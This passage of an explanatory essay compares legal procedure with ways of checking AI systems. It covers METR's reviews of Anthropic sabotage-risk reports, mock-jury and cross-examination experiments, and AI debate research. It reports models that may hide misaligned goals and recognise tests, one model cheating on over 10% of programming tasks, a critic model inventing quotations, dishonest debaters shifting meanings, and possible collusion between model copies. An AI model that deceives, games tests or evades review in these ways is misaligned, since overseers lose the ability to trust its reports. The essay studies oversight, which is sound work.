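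METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed several steps in the argument. It thought a model might hide simple misaligned aims without reasoning about them in writing. It also thought the model might recognise tests and behave better in them, again without writing this down, which would make the results of Anthropic's own alignment tests less reliable. It wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of future models, would be too complex for the model.

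Anthropic cited its auditing games, in which auditors looked for planted behaviours, as evidence that it could find hidden problems. METR was unimpressed. It replied that the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, and that some auditors had been able to search the training data. METR was more worried about rare or sophisticated misbehaviour, on which the games offered little evidence.

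METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its training had scaled up between models. METR wanted to look for inconsistencies by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's.

### A second round

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the first version METR received, and a separate review covers the version Anthropic revised in response. Because both reviews are published, readers can see what the criticism changed.

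METR again saw the passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Significant issues fell from 8 to 6 between the two reviews, and minor ones from 15 to 9. For instance, after the revision METR dropped its objection that Anthropic treated one stage of training as almost the only likely source of dangerous goals. It then moved from mostly agreeing to agreeing with the claim that Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to produce such goals.

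METR was less convinced by the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, rating itself "uncertain" about it in both reviews. Anthropic had used artificial scenarios to tempt the model into misbehaving, and METR expected the model to recognise that they were artificial. METR had also seen the model cheat in its own tests, including in more than 10% of attempts at one set of long programming tasks. METR reasoned that if Anthropic's tests had missed milder problems like this, they could have missed worse ones.

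The two sides also disagreed about a survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff members believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and recommended testing the model's abilities instead of running a small survey.

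Anthropic told METR privately that its own experiments on whether the model could carry out harmful side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

In both reviews, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and considered several of the supporting claims weak. In a summary of the two reviews, METR (2026) explains that its confidence came partly from the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence isn't available before a model's release, when a safety review would be most useful.

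Contestation depends on the critic's freedom to find fault, but Anthropic, the company under review, decided what to share with METR and, in 2026, could veto publication of the review. METR says it rephrased one minor point to protect confidential information, without affecting its main conclusions. METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. It wants future agreements to let the company remove confidential details but not block a review.

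In May 2026 METR (2026) published its review of the section on AI systems that automate research in another Anthropic risk report, again with an original and an updated version. The arrangement remains voluntary. METR could only ask Anthropic for access, whereas a defendant can ask a court to order disclosure of the source code behind machine evidence.

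## Rival advocates and rival experts before lay judges

A juror who hears two chemists disagree about a test result is in much the same position as the payroll manager. Neither the juror nor the manager can repeat the experts' work, and each expert serves one side. Economists have modelled when rival advocates should help a lay judge, and psychologists have run simulated trials since the 1970s to test whether they do.

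### When opposed interests are enough

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advocates who can hide facts but cannot fake them. Suppose a payroll program passes six of its ten tests, and the manager should accept it only if it passes at least 70%. The manager can check any result they are shown, but never considers that some may be missing and calculates the pass rate from only the results they see.

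If only the developer presents evidence, the manager sees the six passes and accepts a bad program. A shrewder manager could catch this without a critic by counting the four missing results as failures, since the developer would have shown every pass. But they would have to know that there were ten tests, that the developer had all the results, and what the developer wanted.

The manager doesn't need this knowledge if a critic has the same ten results. The critic shows the four failures, and even the naive manager sees a pass rate of 60% and rejects the program. If the program had passed eight tests, the critic could have shown only two failures, and the manager would have accepted it. The same holds whenever one side wants a higher figure and the other a lower one. Any decision that differs from the one a fully informed judge would make hurts one side, and that side can correct it by showing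 all the evidence. The judge then only has to draw the right conclusion from it.

The advocates' interests must be opposed. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated judge. For example, two developers who both wanted approval would hide the failures.

The critic also needs the resources to find the facts. Suppose it can run only five of the ten tests and has to choose them before it sees the developer's case. Six passes and two failures still make a pass rate of 75%, so the manager will reject the program only if the critic finds at least three of the four failures. If it picks its five tests at random, it has about a 26% chance of doing so. If it could first see which results the developer had left out, it would find all four, so going second can make up for running fewer tests.

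*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) compares adversarial trials, which the parties run, with inquisitorial ones, in which the court leads the investigation. In the paper's model, the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But each side can investigate only as far as its wealth allows, which can lead to poor decisions and large inequalities.

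The argument fails completely when the judge cannot check the facts. If the developer says all ten tests passed and the critic says four failed, a manager who cannot read the results has no reason to believe either. The AI experiments with hidden stories avoided this problem by using software that marked genuine quotations.

Even when everyone accepts the facts, advocates can offer rival interpretations of them. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, model a court that must choose between two such interpretations but cannot perfectly tell which fits the evidence better. An advocate who moves further from the most likely interpretation wins less often but gains more from a win. The court's decisions are biased towards the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. This bias is worst when judges are poor at comparing interpretations, and it disappears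 as they get better at it or as the evidence accumulates.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that a judge can learn less from several advocates than from one. When disclosing checkable evidence is burdensome, each advocate may disclose less because others might do it.

Economists disagree about whether rival advocates inform a decision better than a neutral investigator. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds that they do, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can use the burden of proof to hold silence against whichever side was more likely to have evidence. The naive manager lacks the sophistication to do this. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither system is always better. In their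 model, the parties know more than a neutral investigator, but the court sees only the evidence most favourable to each side. The investigator averages all the evidence collected.

### Paying someone to look for evidence

In these examples the parties already have the evidence or can get it easily. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider who will make the effort to find it. In their model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision maker can choose change A, an opposite change B, or the status quo. Evidence may exist for A, for B, for both or for neither. If there is evidence for both, it cancels out and the status quo is best. Nobody can verify effort or evidence well enough to write a contract about it, so pay can depend only on the decision.

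Suppose that each search costs £1,000 and finds evidence 40% of the time. The advocate for A wins if they find evidence and the advocate for B does not, which happens 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). A prize of £4,167 is just enough to make searching worthwhile. On average, the decision maker pays the two advocates £2,000 in total, which is what their searches cost.

A single investigator who does both searches has a conflict of interest, because after finding evidence for A, they would lose their bonus by also finding evidence for B. Searching on one side leads to a change 40% of the time, and searching on both sides leads to one 48% of the time. The second £1,000 of effort raises the chance of a bonus by only eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £12,500 to make that effort worthwhile. The same two searches now cost the decision maker £6,000 on average. If each search succeeded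 half the time or more, no bonus would work, because the second search would not make a change more likely. Paying for the status quo instead would reward an investigator who never searched.

This is a good argument for separate advocates when rewards depend on the verdict, as they do in debate training. It does not apply to an investigator who cares about the truth, or to one whose employer can later check the answer and pay for accuracy. The model also assumes that the agents cannot forge or conceal evidence. This may not hold for AI systems, since the critic that Google DeepMind trained to argue before a handicapped judge routinely invented quotations.

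Beniers and colleagues add a second period of searching. Once one advocate has found evidence, the other can at best restore the status quo, and will stop searching unless paid for that outcome too. This means paying advocates more than enough to compensate them for their effort. The decision maker can save money by having one side search first and setting the other side's reward according to what the first side found, but this takes longer or leaves less time for each search. A proposer followed by a critic works in this order, and the critic can earn its reward simply by defeating the proposer's case.

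### What students did when they played lawyers

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the best-known experiments on adversarial procedure. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested the claim that advocates uncover more facts. They asked 104 first-year law students to prepare a case about a man who had stabbed a friend during a fight and pleaded self-defence. They told half the students to win for a client, with part of their pay depending on the verdict, and the other half to help the judge reach a fair decision. The students spent points to buy facts, then chose which to present. Depending on the student, 25%, 50% or 75% of the available facts favoured their side.

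Advocates searched harder than neutral students only when the facts were unfavourable. When a quarter of the facts favoured them, advocates bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. The two groups did not differ reliably when the facts were balanced or favourable. Pairs of advocates did not present more separate facts to the judge than neutral pairs did.

They did change the balance of the evidence. The table shows the share of the presented facts that favoured one side.

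| Who presented | 25% of facts favourable | 50% favourable | 75% favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral students | about 25% | about 50% | about 75% |
| An advocate for this side and a neutral student | 33% | 60% | 88% |
| Two opposing advocates | 36% | about 50% | 64% |

Two advocates made a one-sided case look closer than it was. Lind and colleagues point out that this helps when the first facts to emerge are unrepresentative, because the losing side looks for the rest. But if three-quarters of the facts are against a party, the judge gets a misleading picture. No judge decided these cases, so the experiment cannot show which effect matters more for accuracy.

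Advocates were also slightly more candid when facing another advocate. On an index where 1 means presenting only favourable facts, they averaged about 0.85 against an opposing advocate and 0.95 against a neutral student. Lind and colleagues suspect that keen advocates misread some unfavourable facts as helpful. Diamond and Zeisel (1977), reviewing Thibaut and Walker's *Procedural Justice*, suggest that advocates may prefer to admit a damaging fact before the other side reveals it.

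Diamond and Zeisel also doubt that real lawyers search hardest in their weakest cases. A busy lawyer may settle a weak case and spend the time on one they can win, whereas each student had only one case. AI debaters are more like the students because a developer can give every case the same budget.

Diamond and Zeisel describe another Thibaut and Walker experiment that comes closer to testing judgement. Half the participants first read a series of cases in which similar conduct had usually been unlawful. All participants then heard 25 facts suggesting that the defendant had acted lawfully and 25 suggesting the opposite. The earlier cases influenced verdicts less when two opposing presenters gave the facts than when one person gave them all. This fits the later finding that debate helped people with strong views about COVID-19, but the 1970s experiment had no right answer because its evidence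 was evenly balanced.

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, tested how well adversarial procedure and judge-led questioning uncovered hidden facts. Neither was better in general. When only one party knew the decisive fact, judge-led questioning was more likely to bring it out. When the opponent also had some related information, the adversarial procedure did better. An opponent with no idea what the other side is hiding doesn't know what to ask. This helps explain why a critic's access matters, since even a partial view of the proposer's work may help it work out where to look.

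### Fairness is a different result

Thibaut and Walker's most consistent finding was that people liked adversarial procedure. In one experiment, participants were defendants in a simulated trial for business espionage, some believing they were guilty and others that they were innocent. Both the defendants and the observers preferred the adversarial version. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany all chose it over the alternatives, although France and Germany use inquisitorial courts. Students who did not yet know which side they would be on preferred it too.

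Participants were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when their lawyer worked for them instead of the court, and when they could choose the lawyer. Observers cared only about the number of lawyers.

These results concern satisfaction, and a procedure can feel fair without producing more correct verdicts. A manager may feel better informed after hearing a debate and still release a faulty program. Diamond and Zeisel also object that the inquisitorial condition participants rejected in the experiments was sometimes a parody. Real European trials have lawyers on both sides and differ from adversarial trials mainly in that the judge asks most of the questions. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that the best procedure may lie between the two extremes.

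### Becoming better at judging, or only harder to convince

Experiments with experts usually measure whether jurors convict less often after hearing one. A lower conviction rate could mean that jurors have become sensitive to the quality of the evidence, or that they have become sceptical of all of it. Hicks (2017), in *Stimulus Material Format Effects on Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Accuracy Factors*, explains the difference using signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people separate meaningful signals from noise. Its measure of sensitivity is

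d′ = Z(share of guilty defendants convicted) − Z(share of innocent defendants convicted)

where Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The following juries are invented.

| Jury | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing an expert | 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| More sceptical afterwards | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| More sensitive afterwards | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |

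The sceptical jury convicts half as many innocent people as before, but it also lets more guilty people go. It is no better at telling the guilty from the innocent; it only requires more evidence to convict. A critic would have the same effect if it made the manager reject more good and bad programs alike.

Penrod and Cutler (1989), in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, report experiments designed to separate the two effects. Mock jurors watched a videotaped robbery trial that depended on one eyewitness. In some versions the robber wore a disguise and showed a weapon, two weeks passed before the line-up, and the police gave suggestive instructions, all of which made an accurate identification less likely. In others the conditions for identification were good. The witness was either 80% or 100% confident, though research had found confidence to be only weakly related to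 accuracy.

The first of these experiments had 538 student jurors. Without an expert, their estimates of whether the identification was correct differed by only 0.12 standard deviations between good and poor conditions. When a psychologist testified for the defence about memory, the gap grew to 0.53. The testimony made jurors more sensitive to the conditions without making them more sceptical overall.

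In a second experiment, with 290 students, 57% of the jurors convicted when there was no expert, 30% when the court appointed one, and 42% when each side had its own. The court-appointed expert made jurors more sceptical but no more sensitive. Opposing experts also made them more sceptical, and produced the only statistically significant gain in sensitivity. Standard instructions from the judge about eyewitness evidence had no benefit.

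The contrast with the court-appointed expert is striking because the researchers used the same footage for that expert and the defence's, changing only who asked the questions. Penrod and Cutler suggest that jurors weighed a partisan expert's testimony together with the other evidence, but treated the court's expert as a separate authority. A manager might therefore defer to a neutral reviewer, but look at the evidence after hearing from a partisan critic.

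The result for opposing experts calls for more caution. Under questioning, the prosecution's expert admitted that the research met scientific standards and that most psychologists disagreed with him. He thus conceded much of the dispute in front of the jurors, which a more determined opponent might not do. The trial was also fictional, so there was no true verdict. The study instead measured jurors' sensitivity by whether they relied on the conditions that memory research had found to matter.

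Jurors already understood that disguises and long delays make identifications less reliable, but without an expert this knowledge hardly affected their verdicts. Similarly, Hicks's participants noticed and remembered the important details whether they read, heard or watched the testimony, but did not apply them equally to their verdicts. In the earlier studies she reviewed, written testimony had produced greater sensitivity than video. This is mildly encouraging for AI debates, which people usually read.

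### When the expert's own work is in dispute

Levett and Kovera (2008) had mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence's expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version explained the flaws. The opposing testimony made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general. They convicted more often after reading it, whether or not it addressed the research methods. If it had helped them recognise bad science, it should have damaged the flawed research more than the sound research.

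Levett and Kovera's result may differ from Penrod and Cutler's because the jurors had to judge different things. In the robbery trial, the experts gave jurors a way to assess an eyewitness, and the facts they needed, such as the disguise, were easy to understand. In Levett and Kovera's trial, jurors had to assess the expert's science with only another expert to help them. The payroll manager is in the same position as Levett and Kovera's jurors when a critic attacks the program's logic, but closer to the robbery jurors when the critic points to one employee's wrong pay.

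Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) tested competing experts on mathematics problems. Participants with less mathematical skill improved enough to match the more skilled ones when the experts faced a penalty for lying, faced a chance that someone would verify their statements, or exchanged reasons for their answers. Hearing rival answers alone did not close the gap. Because the problems had right answers, the researchers could score the decisions, which makes this better evidence of improved judgement than a change in conviction rates. The results also suggest that an opponent is more useful when lying is risky or when the parties have to explain themselves.

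In AI debate, the parties give reasons but face a penalty for lying only if the developer creates one. A developer could verify a random sample of a critic's statements and deduct reward for false ones. Google DeepMind penalized its critic for length but not for falsehood. Questioning the parties is another possible safeguard, but *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) finds that it can discourage them from gathering evidence if their own side cannot repair the damage afterwards.

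### Assigned and sincere dissent

Companies and governments sometimes appoint a group member as devil's advocate, to criticise a plan whatever they think of it. An AI critic that must always object is in a similar position. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on the technique found that people made better decisions after hearing a recommendation and a devil's advocate than after hearing an expert's recommendation alone. The results were less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which someone defends a complete alternative plan based on opposite assumptions.

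Schwenk's results give some support to the critic's simpler role, since the devil's advocate resembles a critic and the defender of the alternative plan resembles a second debater. But the people in those experiments often worked on business problems they could understand, so a good objection could prompt them to think again. An objection won't have that effect if the manager can't follow it.

Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. A sincere dissenter led the rest of the group to produce more and better ideas than a devil's advocate did in any of three versions of the role. People may take a challenge less seriously when they know the speaker is playing a part, and the speaker may argue with less conviction. The experiment measured the group's ideas, so it does not show that sincere dissent leads to more correct decisions.

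Sincerity may improve an AI model's arguments, since models won more debates when defending what they appeared to believe. It is less clear how sincerity would affect the judge. People can tell partly from a colleague's reputation and past conduct whether the colleague means an objection. A model can write the same confident objection whether or not it believes it, and the manager has little to go on except the instructions the model received.

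### Which conditions AI debaters can meet

Some of the conditions are easier to arrange with AI systems than in court. Zero-sum rewards make the parties' interests exactly opposed. A developer can give both sides the same model and computing power, whereas defendants and prosecutors rarely have equal budgets. Two copies of a model learned the same things in training, so each has some idea of what the other might be hiding. This resembles the situation in which Block and colleagues found adversarial procedure more effective.

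However, two copies of a model may overlook the same bug, in which case Milgrom and Roberts's assumption that someone with a reason to reveal a decisive fact has that fact would fail. A critic from another developer might notice the bug, but it might also be weaker than the proposer or know less about how the proposer works. Human experts who trained together also share blind spots, but each side in a trial can look for an expert who thinks differently.

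Opposed rewards also do not guarantee opposed behaviour. A lawyer who secretly helped the other side would risk their career, and the client could sue. Two models that learned to cooperate would face no such consequences unless the developer noticed, and the dispute would look ordinary to the judge.

A judge's ability to check the evidence depends more on the task than on the parties. The manager can run a program on an input that the critic supplies, but may have no such test for a long chain of reasoning about a new drug or a legal strategy. The critic then becomes a rival expert of the kind Levett and Kovera studied, and the manager may trust neither side.

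## Cross-examination of witnesses and of language models

In a trial, a lawyer may cross-examine, or question, a witness who has given evidence for the other side. John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Griffin (2024) thinks this may be the most cited phrase in evidence law (*False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*). If Wigmore was right, the payroll manager might not need a rival expert, because a good questioner could get the truth out of the model that wrote the program.

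Wigmore's claim combines two claims that researchers can test separately. Questioning might make testimony more accurate, because witnesses correct their mistakes when pressed. It might also help listeners tell accurate testimony from mistaken testimony, even if no witness changes their account. For example, a witness who sticks to a mistake but visibly struggles to defend it gives the jury a reason to doubt the testimony.

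### What questioning does to testimony

Lawyers usually cross-examine to get admissions that favour their client, or to give the court reasons to doubt what the witness said, rather than to help the witness remember. Most of their questions are leading questions, which suggest the answer, because open questions let the witness say something damaging. Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012), in *Disorder in the courtroom*, note that legal textbooks advise lawyers to take their own witnesses through events in order, but to approach the other side's witnesses indirectly.

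For *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed 22 students a video of a staged theft and recorded what they remembered. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister questioned each student. The researchers had told the barrister that the client would benefit if the student's account changed on four specific points. Sixteen students changed their accounts on at least one of these points, including three who did so on three points, and none changed all four. The students changed right answers as well as wrong ones, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26%.

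Some of the students had discussed the video with a partner who, unknown to them, had seen a slightly different version. Their first accounts were less accurate than those of students who had watched alone. After cross-examination the two groups were equally accurate, so the students who had watched alone must have lost more accuracy. But the barrister cross-examined every student, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from four weeks of forgetting.

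Children change their answers more often. Zajac and Hayne (2003) took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station and asked them four yes-or-no questions about it six weeks later. After another eight months, an interviewer tried to talk each child out of all four answers, right or wrong. If a child remembered trying on handcuffs, for example, the interviewer suggested that somebody had told the child to say so. About 85% of the children changed at least some of their answers, and they were as likely to abandon right answers as wrong ones. Accuracy fell by roughly 20% even among children who had not been misled beforehand. In a later experiment, nine- and ten-year-olds gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but still changed 40% of the right ones.

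Zajac and colleagues describe a similar result from real trials, in a study of court transcripts in which children aged 5 to 13 gave evidence about sexual abuse. Three-quarters changed at least part of their testimony under cross-examination, and some withdrew their allegations. It is unknown whether the allegations were true, so nobody can say how many of the changes were corrections. The laboratory studies are useful because the researchers know what happened and can check the children's answers against it.

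Indiscriminate pressure does the most harm to witnesses who are mostly right. Suppose a witness answers 20 yes-or-no questions and gets 16 right. A lawyer then talks the witness out of a quarter of the answers, regardless of which are right. The witness gives up four right answers, corrects one wrong one, and finishes with 13. To become more accurate, this witness would have to be more than four times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. If a witness starts with more than about 71% of answers right and gives up 40% of those, as the older children did, even correcting every mistake leaves the witness less accurate than before. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that is usually right and changes its answer when a user objects.

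An online experiment with 181 adults had more mixed results. The participants watched a sequence of photographs in which a woman steals from a university department, then answered 20 yes-or-no questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Three to five days later, 151 of them answered a mixture of simple questions and questions worded as a lawyer might ask them, while the other 30 answered only simple questions. In this experiment and a second one, questions containing one or two negatives sometimes lowered accuracy. Leading questions did not lower it and sometimes raised it. People whose initial confidence ratings distinguished well between their right and wrong answers were also more likely to improve under questioning.

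This was a gentle form of cross-examination, since half of the leading questions pointed to the correct answer and participants read them on a screen with as much time as they liked. The scoring of the negative questions is debatable. When the lockers in the photographs were blue, the researchers counted "no" as the right answer to a question beginning "Is it not right that", although many English speakers would answer "yes" and mean the same thing. Some of the errors may therefore be misunderstandings rather than failures of memory, but a court that records a one-word answer could misinterpret it in the same way.

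Preparing witnesses can prevent some of the damage cross-examination does to their accuracy. For *Evidence in Court*, Wheatcroft and Ellison (2012) had a practising barrister question 60 mock witnesses in a practice courtroom, using either a complicated script or a simpler equivalent. The half who had received a booklet about cross-examination beforehand gave more right answers and made fewer errors than the rest. Wheatcroft and Ellison suggest that warning witnesses about misleading tactics can protect against them. If so, a witness's accuracy under ordinary cross-examination depends partly on how familiar they are with lawyers' tactics.

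### Whether listeners learn anything

Questioning that makes testimony worse could still help a jury if it damaged the testimony of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones. *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022) tested this with witnesses who had tried to identify a culprit. Some were then told that they had picked the right person.

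Confirming feedback can distort an eyewitness's confidence and memory. In a 1998 experiment, Wells and Bradfield showed 352 people footage of a gunman and then a set of photographs that did not include him, so everyone who picked a photograph was wrong. Those who heard that they had identified the suspect became more certain and remembered having had a better view of the gunman's face and having paid it more attention. Listeners can normally tell accurate from mistaken eyewitnesses to some extent, but Smalarz and Wells found that giving confirming feedback to a witness undermines this ability.

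Lebensfeld and Smalarz had 128 people watch recorded testimony from accurate and mistaken witnesses. Some saw only the witness's initial evidence, and others also saw the cross-examination. Under cross-examination, most of the witnesses admitted that feedback they had received might have influenced some or all of their recollections. But the people who saw these admissions were no better at telling which witnesses were right than those who saw only the initial evidence.

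This is probably because the admission applies to accurate and mistaken witnesses alike. It gives the listener a reason to doubt both, but cannot restore the confidence each would have expressed without the feedback. Similarly, if a critic gets a model to concede that its training may have biased it, the concession might be true but would not help the manager decide whether this particular program is correct.

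Preparing for cross-examination can even make mistaken witnesses more convincing. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe a 1981 experiment in which people saw a staged theft and tried to identify the thief. The researchers told half of them to rehearse their answers because a lawyer would try to discredit them. Among witnesses who had identified the wrong person, those who had rehearsed were more confident during cross-examination. A booklet about lawyers' tactics may help witnesses report what they remember, while rehearsal makes them surer of it even when it is wrong.

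Cross-examining an expert also requires jurors to understand why the answers matter. Chorn and Kovera tested this in a 2019 study, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*. An expert gave evidence based on an intelligence test. In some versions the test was less reliable, and in others the psychologist who gave it already knew what result to expect, which could have biased the scoring. For some of the 192 mock jurors, a well-informed lawyer got the expert to explain these issues and admit outright that the psychologist's expectations could make the test invalid. The jurors did not become better at evaluating the test.

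Chorn and Kovera accept that a different cross-examination might have worked, though they could not think what else the lawyer should have asked. Professionals did little better in a separate experiment, where the quality of the test made no difference to whether 111 judges would admit the evidence or whether 95 lawyers would try to exclude it. But in two earlier studies, cross-examination had led jurors to notice when research lacked a control group, a comparison group that did not receive the treatment. Jurors may already have some idea why such a comparison matters. Questioning seems to work better when it points out a flaw the listener can recognise than when it has to explain why something is a flaw.

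### False confidence in the procedure

Griffin argues that faith in cross-examination itself causes harm. Courts tell jurors to judge witnesses partly by their behaviour on the stand, although research has found that body language is a poor guide to lying. Judges may admit questionable evidence because the other side will have a chance to question the witness, even if nobody has tested the evidence in any other way. Appeal courts also cite that chance when they decline to consider trial errors or a defence lawyer's failings. A company could make the same mistake by citing a critic's questioning of its model as evidence that the model's answers were sound.

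Defenders of cross-examination can reply that the experiments don't measure much of what it does. Witnesses who expect hard questions may decide not to lie, and a lawyer may decide not to call someone whose bias the other side would expose. Preparing to question a witness also gives the opposing lawyer a reason to look for payments, grudges and earlier statements before the trial. None of these effects could appear in an experiment where the researchers choose the witnesses and all of them testify.

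This reply works better for liars than for people who are sincerely mistaken, because mistaken people don't know they have anything to hide. For AI models, deterrence would have to come from training. Reducing a model's reward whenever questioning exposed a false claim would discourage it from making claims it could not defend, but would equally encourage it to make false claims that agree with one another.

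The most persuasive cross-examinations do not depend on the witness's demeanour. Griffin recalls a scene in *My Cousin Vinny* in which a witness says he saw the defendants enter a shop as he was cooking breakfast and heard gunshots immediately afterwards. The lawyer gets him to admit that he spent twenty minutes cooking grits, so the two events may have been further apart than he had said. Jurors can work this out without watching his face. Griffin warns that such moments are rare in real trials, but they are the kind to aim for with a language model because it has no demeanour to judge.

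### Questioning an earlier copy

Researchers at OpenAI added cross-examination to debate because dishonest debaters kept changing what they meant. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), people argued about tricky physics questions before a judge who did not know the subject. In early, free-form debates, the judge was often wrong even after an hour's careful work. Stricter rules made the debaters focus on one small claim at a time, but with only 250 characters per argument, they could rarely define their terms precisely. A dishonest debater could then choose whichever meaning best answered the latest objection.

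Suppose, for example, that the proposer claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two more between 5 and 10. If the critic objects that 7 is the only prime between 5 and 10, the proposer replies that "between" includes 5. If the critic objects that the total counts 5 twice, the proposer replies that "between" excludes 5. Either reply sounds reasonable to a judge who is looking at only one part of the argument.

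Under the new rule, the critic can question a copy of the proposer as it was when it made the claim, before the critic revealed its objection. The critic asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, and neither answer protects both the total and the count. If the copy answers yes, the critic attacks the total; if it answers no, the critic attacks the count, because only 7 is left. If different copies give different answers, the critic shows the judge the contradiction.

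The physics debates had the same problem with less obviously ambiguous words. In a question about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. One debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg sank lower, so its displacement increased and water spilled over the side of the tub. The displacement of the ice does increase, but water spills over only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases. Judges found the honest debater's explanation of this hard to follow. The debater could make the point more simply by quoting a statement in which the opponent had already committed to one meaning.

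The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up none of the judge's time until one side quotes an answer. The rules let a debater ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show. This helps expose a proposer that is trying to hold two incompatible positions, but it could also hurt an honest one. If an honest model gives a careless answer one time in twenty, a critic who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one. Showing the judge all ten answers would make it less effective to quote only the careless one.

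People cannot be copied in this way, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes. In one, each debater has a partner who leaves the room before the debate starts. If a debater seems to have changed the meaning of an earlier claim, the partner comes back, reads the debate only up to that claim and answers the same question as the debater. The other team wins if it can tell which answer came from the partner. The researchers had not tried this version when they described it.

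In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which covers questions whose answers may need exponentially long proofs. Without cross-examination, a proposer can describe something enormous, such as the full contents of a computer's memory, only vaguely, and fill in the details to suit each challenge. Cross-examination lets the critic ask isolated copies of the proposer about any single entry. Since the copies do not know why the question matters, the proposer has to settle on one version of the whole memory in advance, even though nobody writes it down.

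The argument assumes that the critic knows how the proposer would answer, which is plausible when both are copies of the same model. A proposer could try to evade every question, and Barnes and colleagues could only hope that the judge would penalize evasion. They reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several examples, but gave no figures for judges' accuracy. Cross-examination also does not help with obfuscated arguments, because no copy of the proposer knows where the flaw is.

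Doubly-efficient debate uses isolated copies of the debaters to produce its shared random numbers. In the protocol Holland and colleagues describe, each debater gets a number between 0 and 1 from a copy of the other at every step. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Because the copies cannot see the debate, they have no basis for choosing numbers that would help their side.

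### One model questioning another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues tried a simpler form of cross-examination on factual claims in *LM vs LM* (2023). An examiner model received a claim and questioned the model that had made it. The examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before deciding whether the claim was true. In one case, a model claimed that Hera was the Greek god of marriage. Under questioning, it answered that the god of marriage was Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

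The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of four collections. The table covers the collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. GPT-3 played both roles, and about half of its original claims were wrong. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Wrong claims rejected | Right claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if it is sure | 21% | about 7% |
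| Cross-examination without follow-up questions | 70% | about 35% |
| One full cross-examination | 67% | about 28% |
| Majority verdict of three cross-examinations | 77% | about 20% |

When asked whether it was sure, the model stood by most of its mistakes. Cross-examination caught many more of them, but it also led the examiner to reject a good number of correct claims. Taking a majority vote over three examinations reduced both kinds of error. Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with a large improvement, but they compare the version without follow-ups with the majority vote. A single examination with follow-ups rejected fewer correct claims than one without, but did not catch more wrong ones.

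The examiner failed to catch false claims when the model's mistakes were consistent with one another. In one examination, the model had claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. The examiner asked for the number of corners, the model again answered eight, and no contradiction appeared. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had given at least one wrong answer under questioning.

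In another test, the researchers had models invent false answers, and ChatGPT, as examiner, rejected between 87% and 99% of them by majority vote, depending on the collection. Because every claim was false, an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The models also date from before developers trained models to reason at length, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but newer models also make consistent mistakes.

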